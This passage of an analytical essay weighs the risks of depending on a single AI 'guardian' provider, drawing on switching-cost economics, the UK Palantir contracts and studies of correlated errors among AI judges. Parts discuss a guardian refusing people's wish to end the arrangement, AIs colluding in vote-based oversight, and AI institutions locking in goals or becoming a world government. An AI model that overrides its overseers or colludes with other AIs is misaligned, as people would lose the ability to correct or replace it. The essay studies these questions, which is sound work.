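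Other countries thought a foreign supply too risky or the bargain unfair. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and many governments take this to include uranium enrichment. When the IAEA's board approved the fuel bank in 2010, 28 countries voted for it and none against, but six abstained, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. Governments like theirs worried that a fuel bank would be a first step towards allowing only some countries to enrich uranium and making the rest buy their fuel. Japan, which produces almost no oil or gas, built an enrichment plant mainly to depend less on imports.

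Some governments also wanted the option of making a bomb, or wanted their neighbours to think they had it. No guarantee of fuel will satisfy such a government. Better deliveries from the guardian would also fail to satisfy people who wanted forbidden knowledge for its own sake or for the power it gave them.

Nuclear buyers had an important advantage over people under a guardian because several countries sell enriched uranium. India could therefore replace its American fuel with French, Chinese and Russian fuel. But switching can be slow when one seller is very large. Russia has more than 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity. When Congress banned Russian uranium in 2024, two years after the invasion of Ukraine, it allowed exceptions until 2028 because American power companies could not replace it all at once.

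A power company also usually has many months to find another seller of uranium, because a typical reactor refuels every one or two years and uranium is compact and easy to store. It can generate electricity from coal, gas, water, wind or sunlight instead. Nuclear power supplies only about a tenth of the world's electricity, and India got only a small part of its electricity from Tarapur.

These alternatives allowed India to refuse the inspections that Congress demanded. If the United States had been the only possible source of electricity, India would have had to open every nuclear plant to inspectors or do without power. Many people would have welcomed the inspections, which might have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. But the United States could have used the same control over India's electricity to demand anything else it wanted.

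## Why is it hard to leave a provider?

When India lost its American uranium, French uranium worked in the same reactors, so India had to change little besides its supplier. Most buyers of complicated technology have more to change. A hospital that moves to a new patient record system has to copy millions of files, retrain its nurses and run the old and new systems side by side for months. This is all part of its switching cost, which is everything a buyer must spend or lose to change provider. If the switching cost is high enough, the buyer is locked in to its current provider.

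### Cheap at first, expensive later

*Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987) describes a two-period market. In the second period, switching sellers is costly, so sellers can charge their existing customers more. Sellers anticipate this and cut their first-period prices, sometimes below the cost of production, to win customers. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), a survey of research on such markets, describes introductory offers as competition for the power to charge more later.

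A high later price doesn't mean that customers lost overall, because an earlier discount may have offset much of it. They lose if they didn't foresee the higher price, or if one person gets the discount and another pays the higher price. Under a guardian, the first generation would get the new medicines while it still had its old factories, but its grandchildren would have to negotiate without those factories.

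The overcharge a customer will tolerate depends on the switching cost, S, and the yearly interest rate, r. Paying an extra x every year forever is as bad as losing x/r today, since that sum in the bank would earn x a year in interest. Leaving for an equally good and fairly priced product makes sense only if x/r is more than S. The customer will therefore put up with an overcharge of up to

x = rS.

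If S, the cost of leaving, is 100 and the interest rate is 5 per cent, the provider can overcharge by 5 a year. But S may grow by 10 per cent a year as the customer stores more files and trains more staff in the provider's methods. After ten years S is then about 259, and the provider can overcharge by about 13. If the overcharge keeps growing at the same rate, then within about fifteen years the customer's total overpayment, discounted at 5 per cent, will exceed the 100 it would have cost to leave at the start. A customer who foresaw this would leave in the first year, even though the overcharge still seemed tolerable.

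### Do locked-in buyers really pay more?

Shane Greenstein studied how American federal agencies bought mainframe computers in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measureable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement?* (1993). Agencies tended to buy again from their existing supplier, and this held after he allowed for other influences on the choice. They also preferred new machines that were compatible with their old ones. This is good evidence that past purchases affect later ones, though it is hard to rule out completely that agencies returned to a supplier because its computers suited their work. The study also doesn't show whether loyal agencies paid too much.

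Switching costs can even lower prices. Jean-Pierre Dubé, Günter Hitsch and Peter Rossi used records of household purchases of orange juice and margarine in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (2009). Shoppers tended to stick with the brand they had bought last, as if switching had a cost. The researchers estimated this cost and simulated how competing brands would set prices with and without it. In some simulations, prices were as much as 18 per cent lower when shoppers faced the switching cost.

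The reason is that a juice company charges old and new customers the same price. If it raised the price to earn more from loyal customers, it would also drive away new ones, who would otherwise be loyal by next month. In these simulations, the incentive to win customers was stronger than the incentive to exploit existing ones. The result may not carry over to large contracts for computer systems, which are much harder to change than juice and where the seller can negotiate a separate price with each buyer. It certainly depends on having rivals. A guardian would have no rivals to win customers from, so competition for future customers would not restrain whoever controlled it if they wanted more from people.

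### The argument over keyboards

A whole society can also get stuck with a technology. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) is about QWERTY, the letter layout on most English-language keyboards, which dates from the typewriters of the 1870s. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought them because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak patented a supposedly faster layout in 1936. David cited wartime US Navy tests suggesting that typists who switched to it would make up the time spent retraining within about ten days of full-time work, but hardly anyone switched.

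Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) shows how chance can lock people in to one technology. In his model, people choose one after another between two technologies, and each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose half of them prefer A and half prefer B, getting the preferred technology is worth an extra 10 points, and every earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 point to its value. People follow their own tastes until one technology is more than 10 adopters ahead, which eventually happens by luck because they arrive in a random order. From then on, even people who prefer the other technology choose the leader, so its lead keeps growing. The other technology might have become better in the long run if more people had adopted it.

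In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the main example. They found that the Navy had designed its tests badly and that Dvorak himself had probably been involved in them. A 1956 government study compared typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout with typists who got extra practice on QWERTY, and found no advantage in switching. None of these tests was large or careful enough to settle which keyboard is better, but David's claim of a large, easily available gain looks doubtful.

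Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early events often shape later choices. They doubt that people often stay with an inferior technology when switching would leave them better off overall, because somebody could make money by helping them switch. A company with a much better keyboard could lend it out free, pay for the training and take a share of the savings. This is a strong argument about ordinary markets, and many products with huge numbers of users have lost them to something better. But it depends on entrepreneurs being free to offer the alternative. The guardian would shut down a company that offered to replace its most advanced goods, however much people stood to gain.

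### How a British ministry got out

Governments do sometimes leave a provider. In March 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the British government launched Homes for Ukraine, which let Ukrainians live with volunteer hosts. The housing ministry urgently needed a system for sharing information about arrivals and about safety checks on the hosts. Palantir, the American software company that also supplied Claude to the Pentagon, offered to provide one free for six months. Contracts Finder (2022), the government's register of contracts, lists the agreement's value as £0.

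According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Homes for Ukraine scheme* (2023), Palantir was able to help set up the system in nine days, and it waived an estimated £3.25 million in fees. The agreement did not oblige the ministry to stay beyond six months. But by September, officials had trained local councils to use the system and had no secure replacement. They argued that removing it would disrupt the scheme and put vulnerable people at risk. The ministry gave Palantir a 12-month contract worth £4.5 million without inviting other bids, and later acknowledged that this did not comply with procurement rules.

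In early 2023, before that contract ended, the ministry looked into leaving. It could commit to building and maintaining its own system, or pay to move the data to another company's product, which might be late or not work well. A delay could have endangered the checks on hosts who took in children travelling alone. The ministry extended the contract for another year at £5.5 million. It knew it could leave, but each September it had too little time to switch.

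The UK government's chief commercial officer had written to Palantir that February to object to free offers that win a company "a commercial foothold". The government said in *Homes for Ukraine*, its reply to a parliamentary committee, that his concerns were not specifically about this scheme, which was an exceptional emergency. The emergency is a fair defence of the March 2022 decision, since paying for a quick system was probably better than leaving refugees waiting while officials compared suppliers. It is a less convincing reason for having no replacement ready two years later.

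The ministry began building its own system in the summer of 2024 and left Palantir when the new one opened in September 2025, three and a half years after the free trial began. The ministry's own account, *From emergency to sustainability* (MHCLG, 2026), reports savings of "millions of pounds a year" in running costs. It gives no exact figure and doesn't say what the new system cost to build, so outsiders can't work out how quickly the change paid for itself. Users also told the ministry that the new system was simpler.

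The ministry had several advantages that people under a guardian would lack. It employed software developers, it had three years of research on what users needed, and Palantir's system kept running while the new one was being built. It also understood the problem, since anyone could explain what a record of housing checks should contain, and writing the software required no secret science.

Larger systems seem harder to leave. Palantir also runs a platform that links patient data across English hospitals, under a contract worth up to £330 million. In June 2026 a committee of MPs urged the government to use a clause that would let it leave in 2027, and argued that lock-in is not inevitable, according to Parliamentary Committees and Public Enquiries' *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector*. In November the government instead extended the contract until 2029. It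 plans to start choosing a new supplier in the second half of 2027, a process that should take 18 months, according to UA.News' *Britain extends Palantir’s NHS contract until 2029*.

Ministers said they wanted to protect continuity of care. According to europeanpowell's *One end date is not an exit*, the campaign group Foxglove replied that the contract already required Palantir to help for up to 24 months after the government ended it. If Foxglove is right, the government could have left earlier without an abrupt stop. Either way, ministers will have had more than two years to prepare, and hospitals will still be using Palantir's platform in the meantime.

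### A legal right to leave

The European Union has passed a law meant to make switching providers easier. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers companies that rent out computing power, storage and software over the internet. These providers can't require more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. The provider must then normally complete the move within 30 days, though it can take up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. It must keep the service running during the move and let customers take their data.

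Providers may charge no more than their own costs for helping a customer switch, and from January 12, 2027 they may charge nothing. Providers that rent out basic computing power must also take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results from the new service. Other providers must offer open connections to their services or, where no common standard exists, export the data in a widely used, machine-readable format.

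The law removes several artificial obstacles, such as high fees for moving files to another provider. Customers still have to retrain their staff, and there may be no competitor worth moving to. The law also lets providers keep their trade secrets, so customers can take their data but don't learn how the service works. Under products-only supply, nearly everything people would need to leave would count as a secret, and there would be better reasons than profit for keeping many of those secrets.

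### What would it cost a civilization to leave?

For the ministry, switching meant paying for a new system while the old one still worked. A civilization that left its guardian might have to live without the guardian's goods until it had built something to replace them. If people needed T years to climb from F, their fallback, back to V, their standard of living with the supply, they would lose V − F in each of those years. The yearly overcharge they would tolerate to avoid this is

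x = (V − F)(1 − (1 + r)^(−T)).

Here r is the yearly rate at which people discount the future. Suppose that V is 100, F is 20, T is 30 years and r is 5 per cent. People would then stay until they were losing about 61 points a year, which would leave them with 39. If they had kept F at 60, they would leave once they were losing more than about 31. If F was 20 and lost skills had stretched the rebuilding to 60 years, they would tolerate a loss of about 76.

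A guardian can also make life worse through constant surveillance, a ban on some harmless way of life, or its own mistakes about what is good for people. Even an aligned guardian that charges nothing might make life 30 points worse than it could be, and people with a low F would still be right to stay.

More patient people would tolerate a much smaller overcharge before leaving. If r were 1 per cent instead of 5, people with an F of 20 and thirty years of rebuilding ahead would tolerate an overcharge of only about 21. But most of the adults who chose to leave would live at the lower standard for much of their remaining lives, and most of the benefit would go to people not yet born. Each generation could therefore admit that leaving was right and hope that the next one would do it.

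### How early choices could become permanent

People might also stop wanting to leave. Suppose someone asks the guardian to end deaths on the roads. It could design cars that never crash, or build compact towns where hardly anyone needs a car. It chooses the cars, and towns spread out because driving is now safe and pleasant. Fifty years later, the guardian asks people which they prefer. They live forty kilometres from their friends and jobs, so they prefer cars, and the guardian concludes that it chose well. Nobody has deceived anyone, and the people may be happy. But their preference is poor evidence that cars were the better choice, because the guardian's decision helped to create it.

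Research could follow a similar pattern. Once the guardian has spent ten years developing drugs for a disease, finding another drug is easier than finding the first way to prevent the disease. If it compares only next year's benefits, it will keep making drugs. A superintelligence would probably notice this problem and explore other directions, and without competitors it could take its time. But it would still have to choose which neglected directions to explore. Today a stubborn biologist can spend her career on an idea that most of her colleagues think is hopeless, and occasionally she is right. Under products-only supply, she could not pursue that idea in any field the guardian had closed.

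Past societies have also shaped what their members wanted, but their institutions changed as leaders died and successors read the old texts differently. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could remove these sources of change. An institution run by AI could store an exact description of its goals in many places and correct any copy that became corrupted. When a new situation made the goals ambiguous, it could ask a preserved copy of the original AI what they meant. It could also check its working systems against that copy and replace any whose aims had drifted. If it held most of the world's economic and military power, nobody on Earth could overthrow it. They conclude that such an institution could probably pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

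This is a claim about what would be technically possible. Such an institution would first require solving alignment, since its AI systems would have to reliably pursue the goals they were given. It would also have to be extremely reliable, because even a constant one-in-a-million yearly chance of permanent failure would more likely than not end it within a million years. But a mistake could last a much shorter time and still be terrible for the people living under it. The copies and repairs that would keep the guardian's medicines coming would also preserve any error in its goals.

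A guardian would have many of the features that Finnveden and his colleagues describe, even if its designers wanted only the ban on dangerous technology to be permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people may have to make such decisions quickly. If AI compresses decades of progress into a few years, somebody may settle who owns the resources of space, or how to treat digital minds, before most people have thought about either question. The British ministry chose a system in an emergency and used it for three and a half years, but people who created a guardian in an emergency might not get to choose again.

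Some protections may be worth making permanent. Few people would object to a guardian that prevented engineered plagues forever, and a ban that any later government could lift would protect people much less. But it is hard to make only the ban permanent when the same provider also supplies everyone's medicine, transport and entertainment. A guardian that enforced a few prohibitions and left production to people would have far less influence over what they came to want.

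### Would an aligned AI help people leave?

If an AI really wants what people want, and people want to leave, it should presumably help them leave. It would be better at this than any company, since it could train chemists, design simpler factories and keep delivering its own goods until the replacements worked. Anthropic offered the Pentagon similar help with replacing Claude, though it had much less reason to be generous. With such help, people would not have to fall to F and then spend thirty years rebuilding by themselves.

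OpenAI and others supplied the Pentagon's replacement, but no other company could replace the guardian. The guardian would have to build its own replacement or teach people how to build it. People could test whether a new factory made good insulin, but they would find it harder to tell whether the factory would still work in twenty years without parts or instructions from the guardian. An honest guardian would tell them, but people who wanted to leave because they had begun to doubt its honesty or judgement would still have to rely on it.

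The guardian's safety mandate would limit its help further, because a complete replacement would need either the forbidden knowledge or a rival AI. Suppose safe technology could raise F only to 70, while V is 100. The guardian could help people raise F from 20 to 70 before they left, which would make leaving far less frightening, but they would still lose 30 points a year for as long as the ban lasted. They would have a reason to leave only if staying did them more than 30 points of harm a year.

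Communities could probably leave one at a time in this limited sense. A town that disliked the guardian's goods could go back to older machines, much as some religious communities do today, and an aligned guardian would have little reason to object. But the town would still be subject to the ban. No community could leave the ban on its own, because a single laboratory that made an engineered plague would endanger everyone, including those who had voted to stay.

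So the hard case is one in which most people want to end the whole arrangement, including the ban. The guardian might think they are mistaken, since they don't know the science it has kept from them, and it may have seen dangers that it can't describe without making them easier to create. If it refuses, the arrangement is permanent whatever people think of it. If it always obeys, a group that wants the forbidden weapons only has to win one vote, even if it does so by misleading voters. The guardian's designers could tell it to obey only a large and lasting majority, but they would have to decide how large and how lasting. The guardian would also have influenced how people voted, having supplied their news, schools and medicine all their lives.

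## Would several AI providers be safer than one?

People can leave a provider more easily when another can take over. If two guardian AIs could each make all the advanced goods, people could use one when the other broke down. If one refused them a drug, they could ask the other whether the reason was good. But both AIs would need the dangerous knowledge, so either could leak it.

### What a spare provider costs

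Let s be the chance that a provider stops supplying people at some point in the next century, and let r be the chance that it makes a catastrophic release in that time. Such a release could be a product that somebody turns into a weapon of mass destruction, or the knowledge of how to build one. Suppose that there are n providers, that each can supply everyone by itself, and that their failures are independent. People lose the supply only if every provider stops, which has a probability of

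s^n.

A catastrophe needs only one provider to make a bad release, so its probability is

1 − (1 − r)^n.

If each provider independently has a 5 per cent chance of failing to supply and a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophic release, going from one provider to three cuts the chance of losing the supply entirely from 5 per cent to 0.0125 per cent, or one in 8,000. It also raises the chance of a catastrophic release from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent.

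Most of the benefit comes from adding a second provider, which lowers the chance of losing the supply by 4.75 percentage points but raises the chance of a release by 0.99 points. Adding one is worthwhile only if a release is less than about 4.8 times as bad as losing the supply (4.75 divided by 0.99). A third provider lowers the chance of losing the supply by only another 0.24 points and raises the chance of a release by another 0.98, so it is worthwhile only if a release is less than a quarter as bad as losing the supply.

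How bad a release is compared with a stoppage depends partly on F, the standard of living people could fall back on without the supply. If their standard of living is 100 with the supply and F is 20, a permanent stoppage lowers it by 80 points. A release that permanently reduced it to zero would be only 1.25 times as bad, so they should want the second provider. But if they could rebuild within a few generations of a stoppage, while a release would kill everyone, the release would be far more than 4.8 times as bad. People who have kept a good fallback therefore have less reason to accept the danger of a second provider.

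### When the boldest AI decides

The formula for a release also appears in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), which considers a group whose members all want the common good and can each take some action alone. If each follows their own judgement, the action happens whenever even one of them overestimates its benefits, so the group will act too often even if nobody is selfish or biased. In one example, an action does 1 unit of harm, and people's estimates vary around the truth with a standard deviation of 1. A single person would wrongly go ahead about 16 per cent of the time, but in a group of four, at least one person would do so about half the time.

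One of their historical cases is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it, because they thought secrecy left nuclear policy to a small elite. Bostrom and his co-authors think it may be too soon to say whether this was a mistake. But the four governments' caution could not keep the mechanism secret once a fifth party chose to publish it. Similarly, if two guardians withheld a new enzyme because they thought it too easy to turn into a poison, people would still get it from a third that disagreed.

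A clever enough group can correct for this. Each member can consider what it would mean if everyone else had decided against the action, and demand stronger evidence before going ahead. In the paper's example, members should act only if they expect a benefit of at least 0.54 units in a group of two, or 1 unit in a group of four. The online essay *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* therefore objects to treating the curse as a flaw in collective action by all kinds of agents. Superintelligent AIs would presumably make the correction, so there is good reason to expect fewer releases through honest misjudgement. The correction would not help if one of the AIs had bad aims or somebody stole its knowledge, and each additional provider would add to those dangers.

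### Letting two out of three decide

One remedy that Bostrom and colleagues propose is a majority vote. Suppose that people have three AIs, that no product leaves a factory until two of them approve it, and that any two can keep the supply going. A catastrophic release then requires at least two AIs to make a mistake, which has a probability of

3r²(1 − r) + r³.

With r at 1 per cent, this risk is about 0.03 per cent. People lose the supply if at least two AIs stop working. With s at 5 per cent, the same formula gives a risk of about 0.7 per cent. Both risks are much lower than with a single provider.

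| Arrangement | Chance of losing the supply | Chance of a catastrophic release |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | 5% | 1% |
| Three providers, each acting alone | 0.0125% | 3% |
| Three AIs, any two of which must agree | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| Three AIs, all of which must agree | 14% | 0.0001% |

If all three AIs had to agree, a release would be extremely unlikely, but one broken or overcautious AI could stop every delivery. Bostrom and his co-authors treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as an example.

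The two-of-three rule works only if no AI can act alone. Engineers could enforce this for stored information with secret sharing. They choose a straight line whose height at zero is the secret number, and give each AI one other point on the line. Any two points determine the line and so reveal the secret, while a single point is compatible with every possible secret. *An international project to develop AGI*, a note from the research organisation Forethought, suggests splitting an AI's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) between countries in this way.

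Secret sharing protects a recipe only from an AI that can't work it out on its own, and a superintelligence that helped design a drug might easily rediscover the related poison. The AIs would therefore also have to share control of the laboratories and factories, so that none could make anything without another's help.

The AIs must not collude either. If two of them traded votes, or if one government could give orders to both, their two approvals would amount to one. The calculation also assumes that the AIs make mistakes independently, and researchers have tested this assumption on today's AI models.

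### Do different AIs make different mistakes?

Copies of one AI share its faults, so the three guardians would need different designs and preferably different makers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports the closest test of such a panel. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, models from three competing companies, judged which of two answers to a request was better, and their verdicts were compared with trusted labels. On 400 general pairs, each model was right more than 90 per cent of the time. But the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means errors are unrelated and 1 means the models always err together. The models made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

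A standard formula converts this correlation, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Three judges with ρ at 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be equivalent to fewer than two. Majority voting still helped slightly on the general pairs, where it was right 93.3 per cent of the time, against an average of 92 per cent for a single judge. On 300 pairs from a safety data set, the majority was right 68 per cent of the time and the average judge 71 per cent, if ties count as wrong.

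A correlation this high would remove most of the benefit of the two-of-three rule. The chance that two particular AIs both make a mistake is r² + ρr(1 − r), which is about 0.56 per cent when r is 1 per cent and ρ is 0.56. The chance that at least two of the three make a mistake must be at least that high. The risk of a catastrophic release would therefore be at least about 19 times the 0.03 per cent expected if mistakes were independent, and more than half the risk from a single AI. However, the models in the experiment were wrong about 8 per cent of the time, and the correlation might be lower or higher for rarer, more serious mistakes.

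Measuring how often pairs of AIs are wrong together can also be misleading. Suppose three AIs are each wrong about half of all questions, and any two are wrong together on a quarter, as they would be if their errors were independent. The questions fall into four equal groups. If all three AIs are wrong about one group, and a different AI alone is wrong about each of the others, a majority vote fails on a quarter of the questions. If instead a different pair is wrong about each of three groups, and no AI is wrong about the fourth, the vote fails on three-quarters.

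Measuring how often every model fails at once avoids part of this problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. Every model was wrong on 17 problems (5.2 per cent), about 2.5 times as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. Voting among the models could not have produced the right answer to any of these 17 problems, because no model gave it.

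The problem of shared errors may get worse as AI improves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models. In one large set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this, because two good models that both give the right answer will both be marked wrong, but it would be rash to assume they explain all of it.

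Shared errors also make one AI worse at checking another's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A guardian checking another guardian's drug could approve a mistake it would have made itself.

Judging whether a product will one day cause a disaster partly requires forecasting, and human forecasters seem to differ from one another more than AIs do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A human committee might therefore catch errors that all three AIs missed, if its members knew enough to understand the product.

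Still, some differences between AIs are useful. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates and found that errors had a correlation of about 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Hossain and colleagues found that a panel of six leading models was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and that adding five weaker models roughly doubled this to 3.8. On the safety data, this mixed panel was also the most accurate of the panels they tested. A less capable AI can be a useful checker because it makes different mistakes, although it might not understand a superintelligence's most advanced designs.

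Weak models can also make a panel less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of legal questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a simple vote could not identify which one. People choosing a panel of guardians would have to find out how each one errs, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that they should measure this again after every update. It also warns that coming from different companies is poor evidence that models are independent, because AI companies train on overlapping public data.

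### How many providers are there now?

Several companies make AI of roughly the same quality, so a customer who loses one model can usually find a reasonable substitute, as the Pentagon did. In November 2026 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one general ability index and three points behind on another. Google had new models too. The 21 providers in Chen's experiment ranged from the largest laboratories to makers of small models that anyone can download.

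However, having several AI providers is less secure than it seems, because they depend on the same suppliers. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. If either company stopped operating, every leading AI company would soon have trouble expanding or replacing its equipment.

Today's companies also don't need a competitor's approval to release a model, so the market is much closer to three providers acting alone than to the two-of-three rule. It protects people well against losing one supplier, but much less against the most careless company.

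### One project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) discusses whether Western countries should merge their work on AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially every economically useful task a person can. A merger would end the race between Western companies, which might leave more time for safety work, but it might also prompt China to speed up. A single project would have fewer computer systems to protect, but spies would have a stronger reason to attack it. Competitors can make one another safer, for instance by looking for faults in each other's systems.

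The main risk the note describes is concentration of power. With one project, fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice that someone had made the AI secretly loyal to a particular person. A government could require independent checks and let other companies sell access to the project's AI. But once the project was powerful enough, it could drop those rules, whereas a company with competitors has to keep its customers. The note concludes that a single project would probably be worse, but calls this very uncertain.

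The calculation with s and r leaves out this danger. A second guardian could be worth having for bargaining power alone, as when Native American nations could sell their furs to either the French or the British. But it would help in bargaining only if it answered to different people than the first.

Forethought's note on an international project argues tentatively for a single project, run by a coalition of democracies with at least a temporary monopoly. The monopoly would let the project slow down for a few months when AI was advancing fastest, ban especially dangerous uses and protect its secrets more easily. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, but it could not deploy an AI model alone because that would take a two-thirds majority. This applies the idea behind the two-of-three rule to governments, whose mistakes may be less alike than those of AIs.

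The leaders of all nine founding countries would also have switches to shut down the project's data centres. If any one leader could shut them down alone, and each had a 1 per cent chance of doing so by mistake in a given period, the chance of a mistaken shutdown would be about 9 per cent. The note's author has become more hesitant about the plan, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to get AI companies to solve alignment.

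In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether advanced AI has to be a single agent. He expects many separate services, each with a limited task such as translating a text or designing a machine. Some would develop new services. Together they could do everything a superintelligence could, while competing and checking each other's work, and he argues that collusion among them would be fragile. With separate services, one that made insulin would not need information about plagues.

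But dividing up the work does not create spare providers. If only one service made insulin, its failure would still stop the insulin supply, though electricity and food would continue. Drexler also accepts that such services could help people build dangerous agents and give bad actors new abilities. The case for a singleton, or single world authority, starts from the need to prevent this. If one release could destroy civilization, every additional provider adds another chance of it, and a singleton could prevent any other provider from existing.

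People may not get to choose between one AI provider and several. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI will become a world government in practice if AI improves itself fast enough. The important decision would then be who controls that project.

People on different sides of this debate disagree mostly about whether other providers could stop a dangerous release once one provider had decided to make it. Suppose that three providers act separately, and that each of the other two has an independent chance c of catching a dangerous release in time. The chance of a catastrophe is then about

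3r(1 − c)².

The risk from three providers is about 2.4 per cent if c is 10 per cent and r is 1 per cent, compared with 1 per cent from a single provider that nobody checks. If c is 80 per cent, the risk from three falls to 0.12 per cent. Three providers are safer than one if c is more than about 42 per cent. People who favour a singleton are usually thinking of technologies for which c is close to zero, while people who favour several projects expect rivals to notice and correct one another's mistakes. Both could be right about different technologies. A rival might repair dangerous software within hours, but an engineered virus could infect millions of people before anyone had identified it.

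## Which safeguards work if the dangerous knowledge must stay secret?

A second guardian would need the same dangerous knowledge as the first, and most other safeguards against dependence would also spread it. In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district introduced Ed, a chatbot for pupils and parents. By July its maker had furloughed most of its staff and Ed was offline, according to IT Brew's *What can IT pros do if an AI vendor disappears?*. The experts quoted there advise customers to use several suppliers and to test a plan for carrying on if one disappears. Customers can also insist on getting the design documents, or train their own engineers to make the product. Under products-only supply, all of these measures except the plan would spread the dangerous knowledge.

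People would have to rely on safeguards that reveal very little, or that reveal secrets only after the guardian has failed.

### How long would a stockpile last?

The simplest safeguard is a stockpile, since stored goods reveal no more about their design than goods in use. Suppose that living standards are 100 with these goods and 20 without them, and that people would need fifteen years to relearn what they had lost. Without a reserve, they would lose 80 points a year for fifteen years, or 1,200 in total. A two-year reserve would prevent 160 points of that loss. People could live normally for two years and then fall to 20, or ration the reserve and live at about 31 throughout. Either way, about 87 per cent of the loss would remain.

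Rationing does not work for every product. A diabetic can't live on two-fifteenths of a dose of insulin, and even refrigerated insulin keeps for only two or three years.

Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) modelled what would happen to farming if the world's electricity grids failed, in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*. In the first year, while farmers rationed their remaining fertiliser, pesticides and fuel, yields of the main crops would fall by 15 to 37 per cent. Once these stocks ran out, yields would be 35 to 48 per cent below normal.

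A reserve is much more valuable when it covers a repair that people know how to make. Large power transformers take 12 to 24 months to build, so a store of spares could spare a country up to two years without power. *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) found that sharing food fairly might prevent famine after a cyberattack on the American grid, but that a year-long recovery from a nuclear electromagnetic pulse could bring widespread famine. In that case, several extra months of food might save a great many lives.

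Larger food reserves could raise world prices and worsen hunger today, according to Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?* A guardian that produced food cheaply could build up the reserves with less harm. But people would need to hold the reserves themselves, because they could not count on getting food from the guardian's warehouses during a dispute. Alternatively, an outside body could hold them, as the IAEA does with its bank of reactor fuel, though people would then have to meet that body's conditions.

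Durable goods act as a stockpile already in use. If a product lasts L years and people own equal numbers of every age, the share still working t years after the guardian stops is 1 − t/L. After fifteen years, no machine with a ten-year life would still run, but half of those with a thirty-year life would. The guardian could also build machines from sealed modules, which a mechanic could replace without knowing what was inside.

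The guardian would have a good reason to keep a remote off switch in its products, in case it discovered that one of them could become a weapon. But if a machine needed regular permission from the guardian to keep running, it would stop soon after the guardian stopped working. Machines that keep people alive should therefore continue to run when they receive no signal.

### A minimum that people can run themselves

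People could also keep food, clean water, electricity and basic medicine on technology they understand, and use it every day even though the guardian's versions are better. This protected minimum would raise F directly.

Researchers have studied food, the hardest part. Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, in *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, assumed that farmers lost all electricity, machines and factory-made fertiliser, and that yields fell to their pre-industrial level, about 60 per cent below today's. People would make up for this by halving waste, making no biofuel and feeding hardly any edible crops to animals. Harvests would then meet about 115 per cent of human needs, and existing stores would last about four months while people adjusted.

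The margin is small and varies by continent. Europe would grow only about 1,300 calories per person a day and North America 5,500, so the plan involves moving about 440 million people between continents on sailing ships. Cole and colleagues leave out politics and economics, and they acknowledge that most of the people who would have to farm by hand don't know how. They also assume a world population of about 7.4 billion. If a guardian's medicine and food had let the population grow to 12 billion, the same harvests would meet only about 71 per cent of its food needs.

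Moersdorf and colleagues predict a smaller fall in yields, but they had no suitable data on improved crop varieties and think their model probably underestimates the loss. But Denkenberger, Cole and colleagues argue in *Feeding everyone if the sun is obscured and industry is disabled* (2017) that with minimal preparation everyone could eat even if something also blocked much of the sunlight. They propose growing mushrooms on dead trees and extracting calories from leaves, among other methods.

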